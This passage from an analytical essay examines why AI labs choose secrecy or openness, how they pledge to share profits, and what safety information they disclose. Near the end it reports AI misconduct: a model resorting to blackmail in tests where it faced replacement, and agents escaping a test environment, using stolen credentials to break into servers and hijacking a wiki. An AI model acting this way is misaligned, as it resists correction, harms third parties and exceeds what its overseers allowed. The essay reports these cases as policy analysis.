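A lab worried about safety would also choose greater secrecy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most careful early case for this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness would mostly do good in the short term, since more people could use and improve the technology, but he worried about the period just before very advanced AI. A developer six months ahead of its competitors can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first. If everyone shares code and research, that lead might shrink to a month, and a developer that spent longer than that on safety would lose to a less careful one.

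Bostrom recognized the counterargument that openness makes it harder for one group to gain control over everyone else. He also thought developers should generally be open about their safety techniques and goals. OpenAI's Charter, which promised to publish less traditional research and more safety research, is close to what this analysis suggests. By Bostrom's reasoning, a lab can publish early and stop later without being inconsistent. But in this argument, secrecy helps safety only if the lab uses its lead to be more careful, which competition discourages.

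The danger and commercial value of AI capabilities usually rise together, so a lab's growing secrecy is not enough to show which one is causing it. Cases where one rises without the other are more informative.

GPT-2 is the best evidence for the safety motive. In February 2019, when OpenAI had no product to protect, it withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later. In OpenAI's *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear misplaced, but it could still have been sincere. Sutskever's email also supports the safety motive, since he had little reason to invent a safety argument in private.

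GPT-3 is evidence against the claim that labs withhold weights for safety. OpenAI sold access to it from 2020 and had still not released the weights five years later, when anyone could download better models. By then the weights could hardly have been dangerous. They would also have earned a competitor very little, so profit isn't a full explanation either. Vincent mentions that labs may also be secretive because disclosing their training data could expose them to copyright claims.

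In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says the larger model performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was selling at the time. Before the release, OpenAI trained copies of the larger model on biology and hacking, as a criminal might, and found that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. This serious safety test gives a reason to release this model while withholding a stronger one.

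The timing points to competition. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, recalls that in January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model for free, Altman admitted to being "on the wrong side of history" about openness. A free competitor reduces what a lab can earn from secrecy. It also reduces the extra danger from releasing a similar model, since criminals can already use the competitor's, so the timing is consistent with both the commercial and the safety explanations.

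OpenAI was careful about what it gave away. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis noted that the models' architecture used only publicly known components. OpenAI said it had trained them with its most advanced techniques, but people who download the models can't see those techniques.

OpenAI's concern about safety was probably real from the start, and it explains why the company initially withheld the full GPT-2 model. From GPT-3 onwards, competition explains more of the company's secrecy, and in 2023 its chief scientist said competition was the stronger reason.

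### Meta's change of course

Meta had fewer reasons to be secretive. It makes its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and in February 2023 it began releasing its Llama series of open-weight models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes the essay's central commercial claim, that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Zuckerberg also argued that Meta needed to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had long depended on Apple's phones, and that releasing one model gave away little in such a competitive field.

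In these statements, Meta was explaining its interests more than making promises, and those interests changed. Meta spent heavily on a new lab and began selling developers access to models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta then kept some models closed, including Muse Spark.

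Meta changed course again in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta released a set of small models called Muse Glimmer and a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Meta also said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

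Meta kept this promise about nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on a high-end Apple desktop computer. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) says Meta gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds in the company's risk framework.

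But by then it was no longer Meta's best model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta had launched the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Safety could justify this, since a more capable model can do more harm. The narrow version of the argument for secrecy, in which a lab protects a model until it has a better one, also predicts it.

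### When giving a model away pays

A company can profit from a free model by selling something that becomes more valuable when people use the model. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing to run them. Every company that builds on a free model is a possible customer, though it can also rent computers from another provider.

Free models can also hurt a competitor that sells access. In the contract-review example from the discussion of metered access, an equally good open-weight model cut the leading lab's income from 0.23 to 0.08. A company that doesn't sell access loses none of its own income this way when it releases such a model. Azoulay and colleagues thought a "rogue" technology giant might use openness against the others this way, while also attracting scarce researchers and influencing the industry's standards. They doubted that Meta would stay open under competitive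 pressure, and Muse Wonder is some evidence that they were right.

A company that trails the leaders also loses less by releasing its model openly, because the model earns little in fees. The publicity, recruits and users it gains from the release can easily be worth more than those fees.

Jamison and Yu tried to measure these incentives. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025, scoring each for openness on six features, such as its weights, licence and training data. They then counted how many developers had built on each model. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the remaining incentive to future benefits, because outside developers find faults and produce useful data that help the company build a better next model.

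The effect of openness on adoption depended on the model's quality, q, on a scale from 0 to 1:

effect of openness = 6.45 − 14.92q

For the median model, with a quality of 0.17, the effect is 3.9, so more openness attracts more developers. The effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the sample. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because few developers have the computers to run the largest models themselves.

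Their estimate of the long-run benefit is less secure, because they didn't observe it directly. They assumed that companies choose how open to be to maximize profit, and set the costs of openness to match companies' actual choices. If a company released a model out of idealism or by mistake, the method would count this as an expected future profit. They also assumed that openness costs more near the frontier. Habibi (2025), which they summarize, provides better evidence on this point, finding that the incentive to release a model may decline as its quality approaches the frontier.

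### DeepSeek and its parent

DeepSeek belongs to the same group as High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that made its money from computerised trading. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it out of trading profits. High-Flyer keeps its strategies secret. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and sell it. It also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model, but withheld the training data.

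The same owner therefore chose secrecy for trading and openness for AI. A general belief in secrecy or openness can't explain both choices, but the likely cost of sharing in each business can. As Kyle's model showed, a trading firm's secret forecast loses most of its value once a competitor learns it. When DeepSeek released R1, American cloud companies could sell access to it without paying DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had never earned much from selling access.

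Liang gave a similar explanation in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's team as its lasting advantage, and said that publishing attracted talented people while giving up almost nothing. In 2016, Sutskever had given much the same reason for OpenAI's openness.

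DeepSeek is a good counterexample to the claim that a company can pay for AI research only by keeping the results secret. Its funding came from trading strategies, which were themselves secret. US agencies also accuse it of copying its American rivals' models through distillation. If so, it may have needed less money than they did.

High-Flyer could in theory have profited from R1 in the way Hirshleifer described. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. There is no public evidence that High-Flyer bet on the fall, which would have been hard to time because it came a week after the release.

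Chinese models have trailed the best American ones since 2023, so DeepSeek has never had to decide whether to give away a model that was clearly the best in the world, which would be a harder test of its openness. If labs keep secrets because of what they would lose by sharing them, DeepSeek would then be under the same pressure as OpenAI.

### Pledges that could survive

The promises so far have mostly been statements of intent, which a company can rewrite. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. In his principles, Altman reserves the right to change position and makes only a modest pledge, which outsiders can check, to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change.

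Other designs make it harder for a lab to change its mind.

| Pledge | How a lab could escape it |
|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Rewrite it |
| Release after a fixed delay | Refuse when the date comes |
| Publication by a third party | Stop handing over new models |
| Contractual duty | Renegotiate, or dispute what the words mean |

A fixed delay reduces the temptation to break the pledge. In the contract-review example, releasing the weights immediately would cost the lab 0.23 a month in fees, but waiting until an open-weight competitor had caught up would reduce the cost to 0.08. Competitors have recently needed about four months to catch up, so a promise to release each model after a year would be much easier to keep than a promise to release it at once. The delayed release would also be less useful to the public, because others would already have matched the model. And the lab might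 still refuse to release the weights if they revealed something about its current methods.

A lab can let a third party control the release of a model. Software companies sometimes deposit their code with an escrow agent, who gives it to customers if the company that wrote it goes bankrupt. A lab could deposit a model's weights in the same way, with instructions to publish them after two years. It couldn't then change its mind about that model, although it could keep the next one secret. The agent would need security as good as the lab's, or thieves could steal the weights from the agent instead.

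Investors can sue to enforce their contracts, but the public usually can't sue over a promise in a blog post. OpenAI's Charter includes a promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building very advanced AI first. According to Tech Brew, notes by Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, show that Microsoft obtained a veto over any merger with such a project when it invested in 2019. Microsoft's contract therefore took precedence over the Charter. A binding openness pledge would need to name a party with the right to enforce it and no interest in waiving it, such as an independent foundation. It would also need to specify what the lab must release and when, since Musk and OpenAI have argued over what "open" means.

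A lab can reverse any form of openness except a release it has already made. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss or R1 can keep using it, whatever OpenAI or DeepSeek decides next.

That permanence is also the main objection to binding pledges. If Anthropic had promised in 2024 to publish every model's weights within a year, it would have to give everyone Mythos Preview, which can break into major operating systems, by April 2027. A sensible pledge would need an exception for dangerous models. If the lab decided when the exception applied, it could use safety as an excuse to protect its profits, so a regulator or an outside evaluator with no financial stake in the outcome would have to decide.

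## Promises to share the benefits

A lab that keeps its models secret can still promise to give away the money it earns from them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made such promises, involving stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A lab can also promise access by publishing weights or charging less.

Promising to share profits conflicts with promising to share access. A lab can share only the profit it makes, so people waiting for money have a reason to want the lab to keep its secrets. Giving others access means giving up some of that profit.

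### What money and access are worth

In the contract-review example, where running the model costs nothing, a lab that has the only model charges 0.5 and earns 0.25. Its customers gain 0.125, the total difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. If everyone could use the model for free, users would gain 0.5 in total.

Suppose the lab sells reviews at 0.5 and gives the public its entire profit. The public then has 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, which is 0.125 less than with free access. Nobody receives the missing 0.125, which is the value of the reviews that people wanted but would not buy at that price.

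But if the lab expects no profit, it may never build the model. If development costs 0.2, the lab can afford to give up only 0.05, a fifth of its profit, and the public's gain depends on how the lab gives it up.

| What the lab promises | Lab's profit before development costs | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| A fifth of its profit | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Free access for the last fifth of the model's useful life | 0.20 | 0.20 |
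| A price of about 0.28 instead of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| All of its profit | 0 | 0.375 |
| Free access from the start | 0 | 0.50 |

The lower price does the most good because it benefits every existing customer and brings in new ones, whose payments make up for much of the lost income. It also doesn't require the lab to release weights that criminals could misuse. A real lab can't cut prices as much, since it has to pay for the chips that serve each customer.

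Money has a clear advantage over free access because it can reach people who have no use for the product. For example, a farmer who never signs a contract gains nothing from free contract reviews.

That advantage also creates the conflict. A charity that receives a fifth of the profit and never needs a review gets 0.05 if the lab sells exclusively and nothing if access is free. A country could face the same choice if a public fund owned half of the lab. If all the customers are the country's citizens, the citizens get 0.25 from exclusive sale and 0.5 from free access, so they should favour openness. If only a quarter of the customers are citizens, the citizens get about 0.16 from exclusive sale and 0.125 from free access, so they do better when the lab withholds the model from everyone.

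### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for sharing money is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested rates that rise with the company's yearly profit as a share of world output, much like income tax bands. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, which gives these dollar amounts:

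| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share owed on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, is well below the level at which the clause would first require payment. A company that made $1 trillion in a year would owe about $9 billion, less than 1% of what it made.

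The rates are deliberately low so that signing the clause costs a company little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Because that outcome was unlikely and far off, they estimated the cost of signing in 2019 at about $650 million, not much more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

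This also supports their argument that signing is legal. American courts give managers wide freedom to make donations, and judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook, then valued at $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but nobody would have called them excessive when he received them.

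By the same reasoning, signing gets more expensive as large profits become more likely. A company with a 10% chance of the windfall would face ten times the cost, and more if it expected the money sooner. The clause therefore has the same weakness as a pledge of openness, which is easiest to make before a company has anything to give up, although a signed contract is harder to back out of.

A company might sign a windfall clause out of self-interest, because if all its competitors have promised to donate much of the profit from winning, each has less reason to take risks to win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled such a race and found that companies gain from joining in a wide range of situations, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. In the model, they rarely want to leave after learning how capable their competitors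 are. But the companies must believe that the others will pay, and a clause that takes 1% of a trillion-dollar profit would do little to slow the race.

### OpenAI's capped profit and its replacement

OpenAI once had a stronger rule. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and planned lower limits for later investors. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

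Under this arrangement, investors who had received their capped return had nothing more to gain from secrecy. The non-profit could then give the technology away at its own expense. In a passage that Willison quotes, Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to benefiting humanity.

OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that all owners now hold ordinary stock, which can rise in value without limit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Decoder reported that Microsoft previously had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits.

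The non-profit gave up most of the money from an extraordinary success in exchange for a share of an ordinary one. In a simplified example where the caps totaled $1 trillion and investors were paid first, the non-profit would have received nothing until investors had collected the full $1 trillion.

| What OpenAI eventually returns to its owners | Non-profit's share with caps | Non-profit's share with 26% of the stock |
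|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant restores some of what the Foundation lost in the best outcomes, but OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to calculate how much.

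Supporters of the change can point out that money the Foundation can use soon is worth more than a claim on profits that may never come. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, made this case in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources before the arrival of AGI (AI as generally capable as people). OpenAI also argued that it needed the simpler structure to raise capital.

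The Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. It held $140.2 billion in stock and rights to another $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, though it had owned the stock for only two months. In the past eight months it has approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it isn't classed as a private foundation.

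OpenAI's profit caps were set by contract, but they lasted only six years because the parties agreed to replace them. The public was represented only by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, so it could in principle order OpenAI to share its models more widely. But it would bear 26% of any resulting loss in the company's value, and the other shareholders, who would bear the rest, would object. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people would have to weigh the mission against the share price in both roles.

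### Anthropic's trust, fund and founders

Anthropic has separated control from money more fully. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares that lets the trust elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says the arrangement is designed to insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trustees therefore have no personal reason to favour secrecy, but the design does not oblige them to share access or money.

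Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. This lets directors accept lower profits, but outsiders have little power to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the board balances these interests.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their own (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of the November share sale, and the fund's 5% would be worth about $75 billion at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic also matches employees' donations at up to three to one.

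Anthropic's own filing calls its founders' giving pledge voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledge's value also depends on the share price, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) emphasises. It was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, and each $1 change in that price changes its value by about $1.35 billion.

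If publishing the weights of all its models halved Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledge and the fund would together shrink by more than $90 billion. Charities working on malaria or animal welfare, which Pollard describes as preparing for the money, would then have a good reason to hope that the weights stay secret. The founders might care less about the share price than other billionaires, since they plan to keep only a fifth of their stock, but they may care a great deal about how much they can give.

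### Public wealth funds

Charities answer to their boards, so several proposals in 2026 would give the public a direct stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes an April paper in which OpenAI suggested a public fund that would pay dividends to citizens. OpenAI presented the ideas as a starting point for discussion and made no commitments.

According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), by July Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US fund. At the value in the Foundation's tax filing, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $27 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $4 a year.

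A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, which they would pay in stock. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI receipts, including those that supply computing infrastructure. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. A commission would vote the shares, so the public could block company decisions as well as collect dividends.

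The bill would be far easier to enforce than a pledge, but Roll Call (2026) considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Even so, public stakes in AI companies have support in both parties. Fortune (2026) noted that President Trump had also proposed that the government take equity in these companies, without saying how much.

Critics disagree about whom such a stake would favour. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raises the concern that the government would have a conflict of interest in regulating companies it partly owns. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that labs may want the government as an owner because it would protect them from regulation and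 Chinese competition. If the government lost money whenever a lab released its weights, it would also have a new reason to oppose such releases.

The 50% tax could discourage new companies too. In the contract-review example, a lab that gave up half its profit would keep 0.125, which is less than the 0.2 it spent on development. The tax wouldn't undo the models that OpenAI and Anthropic have already built, but investors in any later company would know in advance that the tax would apply if the company grew large enough.

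In 2024 Altman also suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power that runs a future model, to use, sell or donate. People who used their share would benefit from the model directly, but those who sold it would want access to stay scarce, because free access elsewhere would make the share worthless.

### Profits that outsiders can't see

Anyone can check a promise of access by trying to use the model, though they can't tell whether the lab has a better one. A promise to share profits is harder to check, particularly if the lab earns those profits by using its model in-house.

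A promise to share "profits from AI" would lead to long disputes about what to count. When a lab sells access to a model, its customers have records of what they paid, but no money changes hands when the lab's own researchers use it. The benefit of that internal use appears later as a better product or lower costs, and nobody can say how much of it came from the model.

Profits from trading with a lab's model can appear in another company's accounts. Suppose a lab has promised the public a fifth of its profits, and a trading firm with the same owners makes $1 billion using the lab's secret model. If the firm pays the lab $100 million for the model, the public gets $20 million instead of $200 million. DeepSeek and High-Flyer are structured in a way that would allow this, although there is no evidence that they do it.

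Tax authorities deal with similar tricks by asking what an unrelated company would have paid. That works for office space or steel, which unrelated companies also buy. A secret model has no other buyers, so there is no market price to use for comparison.

Sanders's bill shows how rules written for sales can miss internal use. It would require anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI services to report the purchase, but a lab that uses its own model has no purchase to report. A lab that sold no AI and made its money from trading might argue that it had no AI receipts and so owed no tax. The bill would also make companies separate their AI and non-AI businesses. If that left the trading arm outside the public's stake, the arm's owners would gain by having the lab charge it as little as possible for using the model.

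The Windfall Clause has a different gap. Because it applies to each company's profit separately, ten related companies that each made $120 billion would owe nothing, while a single company that made $1.2 trillion would owe almost $11 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about accounting tricks and contractual loopholes, and thought careful drafting could prevent some of them. Trading profits would rarely be large enough to trigger the clause anyway. Kadan and Manela estimate that private information about US shares is worth $9 billion a year, less than a tenth of the profit at which payments begin.

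### Giving back other people's money

Sharing trading profits would do less good than it seems, even if a lab paid out everything it promised. A lab that trades on a forecast gains mostly what other traders lose, the kind of pecuniary effect that Hirshleifer described, so sharing the profit mostly redistributes money. When a lab sells contract reviews, by contrast, its customers have already gained from the service, and sharing the profit adds to that gain.

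Suppose a lab spends $2 million on a forecast and earns $5 million by trading on it, at other traders' expense. If the lab donates its entire net profit of $3 million, outsiders are still $2 million worse off than if it had done nothing, and the people who receive the donation probably aren't the ones who lost the money. If the lab pledges only 20% of its net profit, it donates $600,000.

Trading on the forecast may still do some good by making prices more accurate, which can help companies decide what to build, but this benefit would be the same if the lab kept all the money. A promise to share trading profits is therefore weaker evidence of public benefit than a promise to share the same amount from selling a useful product.

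### Stakes, audits and taxes

Equity solves part of the problem of hidden profits, because a shareholder doesn't need to know where a profit came from. If the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's stock, it gets 26% of any dividend, whether the money came from subscriptions or secret trades. Stock is also valuable before there are any profits to tax, which is why Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, prefers a tax on stock to one on profits. A 50% tax on OpenAI's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 would have raised nothing.

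A stake doesn't protect its holder if the profits go to another company with the same owners. A stake also shrinks when the company issues new shares. If OpenAI increased its number of shares by a fifth to raise money, the Foundation's 26% would become about 22%, though of a company with more cash.

Auditors could help with the first problem. They could check which affiliates had used a model and how much computing power each had used, and they could inspect trades after the secret behind them had lost its value. But they would struggle to work out how much of a trading profit was due to the model rather than the traders. A promise that covered the combined profits of the lab and all its affiliates would avoid that question, but companies with large non-AI businesses, such as Google, would be reluctant to sign it.

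Governments can demand records that a charity can't, and ordinary profit taxes already cover profits from trading. But a lab can spend its profits on the next model and owe little tax for years, and a tax usually benefits only one country. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the Windfall Clause as a way to share money internationally without waiting for political majorities. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a compromise between taxes, which may not capture enough of a monopoly's profits, and philanthropy, which is unreliable.

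A government could also tax a lab's computing power instead of its earnings. Computing power is hard to hide, and the tax would apply however a lab used it. A 5% tax would have raised about $445 million from Anthropic in the first half of 2026. But a lab that loses money would owe as much as a profitable one that uses the same amount of computing power, and the tax would raise the cost of providing all services, including free ones.

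Vincent and colleagues propose charging for another input, information. They want journalists, researchers and other producers to form groups that negotiate with AI companies over payment and terms of use, possibly including reporting requirements. Producers who were paid before training wouldn't have to trust the lab's later accounts. Such groups might break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to exempt them. Producers who agreed to a fee in advance would also miss most of the gain if the model turned out to be far more valuable than expected, unless they took part of their payment in shares.

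## Disclosing safety information

People who get none of a lab's profits still bear some of the risks of its models, and they learn about those risks mostly from the lab. Some safety information also reveals how the lab builds its models, so a lab that would rather say nothing has a respectable reason to stay silent.

### What five disclosures reveal

| Disclosure | What the public learns | What competitors learn | The lab's main reasons to hide it |
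|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of dangerous capabilities | How much harm someone could do with the model | How strong the model is | Surprising competitors, avoiding new rules |
| Report of an incident | What went wrong and who may be affected | Little, unless the report describes the lab's systems | Lawsuits and embarrassment |
| Design of a safeguard | Whether the protection is likely to work | How to build one cheaply | Criminals could get around it |
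| Training method that makes a model more reliable | Why the model behaves as it does | How to make a better product | Competition |
| A model's raw reasoning | Whether the model is hiding its intentions | Examples to train their own models on | Competition and embarrassment |

These reasons make a lab wary of different audiences, which helps distinguish them. If a lab wants to protect its informational rent, it worries about competitors and loses nothing by telling a regulator who keeps the information confidential. But if it fears lawsuits, it would rather tell a competitor than a regulator.

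The economic argument for secrecy applies most strongly to training methods. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were looking for a way to make AI do what people want. They published a method in which people compare pairs of outputs and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) applied it to language models. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method later helped make ChatGPT a product people would pay for. A lab that discovered something comparable today would have a strong commercial reason to hide it, even if its safety team had made the discovery.

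The argument also applies to models' raw reasoning, which labs already hide to prevent distillation, and to how labs train models to reason. Redwood Research wants to know more about that training because some methods could teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

Test scores are less clear-cut because a frightening score can also be good advertising, as it was for Mythos Preview. A competitor that copied a safeguard would save some research money but win few customers with it.

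*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that AI companies present secrecy as a safeguard while using it as a competitive asset. Secrecy about a model's raw reasoning can serve both purposes, because publishing that reasoning could help criminals as well as competitors. But neither safety nor competition is a good reason to hide an incident the lab has already dealt with.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

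The best-known measure of what AI companies disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

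The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, all lower than the year before. Meta's score fell by 29 points to 31.

The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a company became more secretive. Some companies certainly did, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training but didn't in 2025. The scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* are also for models that labs have since replaced, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

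Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models. The findings on training data and computing power fit the economic argument, because competitors would especially want that information. Most companies published results from tests of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

The large differences between companies fit the argument less well. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, and less on industry-wide incentives. It notes that xAI disclosed nothing about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them, though Anthropic and OpenAI, which face similar competition, disclosed a good deal. IBM scored 95, but it has no frontier model to protect, so its score doesn't show that a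 frontier lab could be as open without losing ground to competitors. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

The total score is a poor guide to safety, because an indicator about water use counts as much as one about testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Safety research that stays inside

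Labs also do safety research that they never publish. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for very advanced AI, left in 2024 and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Google DeepMind, as described earlier, has reportedly held back research that made Gemini look less safe than its competitors.

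These accounts don't show how much important work goes unpublished. Many results are minor or apply only to one lab's systems, and writing papers for outsiders takes a safety team's time away from the next model. But when a useful technique stays private, other labs may spend money rediscovering it or release models without it.

Companies can also treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of self-driving car companies for *My Precious Crash Data* and found that this was one reason the companies didn't share crash data. The incentive to withhold safety data is probably stronger for cars than for chatbots, because passengers care a great deal about which company's cars crash least.

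A lab that publishes bad news about its own model can also be blamed for a problem that other labs share. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test where it was about to be replaced, and many news stories treated this as a fault specific to Claude. A month later, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described similar tests of 16 models from several companies and found that models from every company sometimes behaved in such ways. A competitor that had run the same test and said nothing would have avoided the headlines. Unraveling, in which outsiders take silence as a sign of bad results, doesn't happen here because they don't know which tests a lab has run.

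### Delays in reporting incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that the company reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers made it public. Around the start of October, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. One incident involved the Australian government, which the agents had now targeted twice. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer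 standards for disclosing incidents.

Learning that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, so informational rent doesn't explain the delay, but fear of the consequences might. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a lab $40 million in legal bills and lost customers, while hiding it would cost $100 million if somebody found out and nothing otherwise. The lab would then save money on average by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery was below 40%.

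A $1 million fine for hiding it would lower that threshold only to 39.6%, but raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 60% would change the lab's decision. The lab also has no financial reason to consider the harm to the wiki's owners while they don't know what has happened, unless they can sue.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The same week it announced those alerts, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

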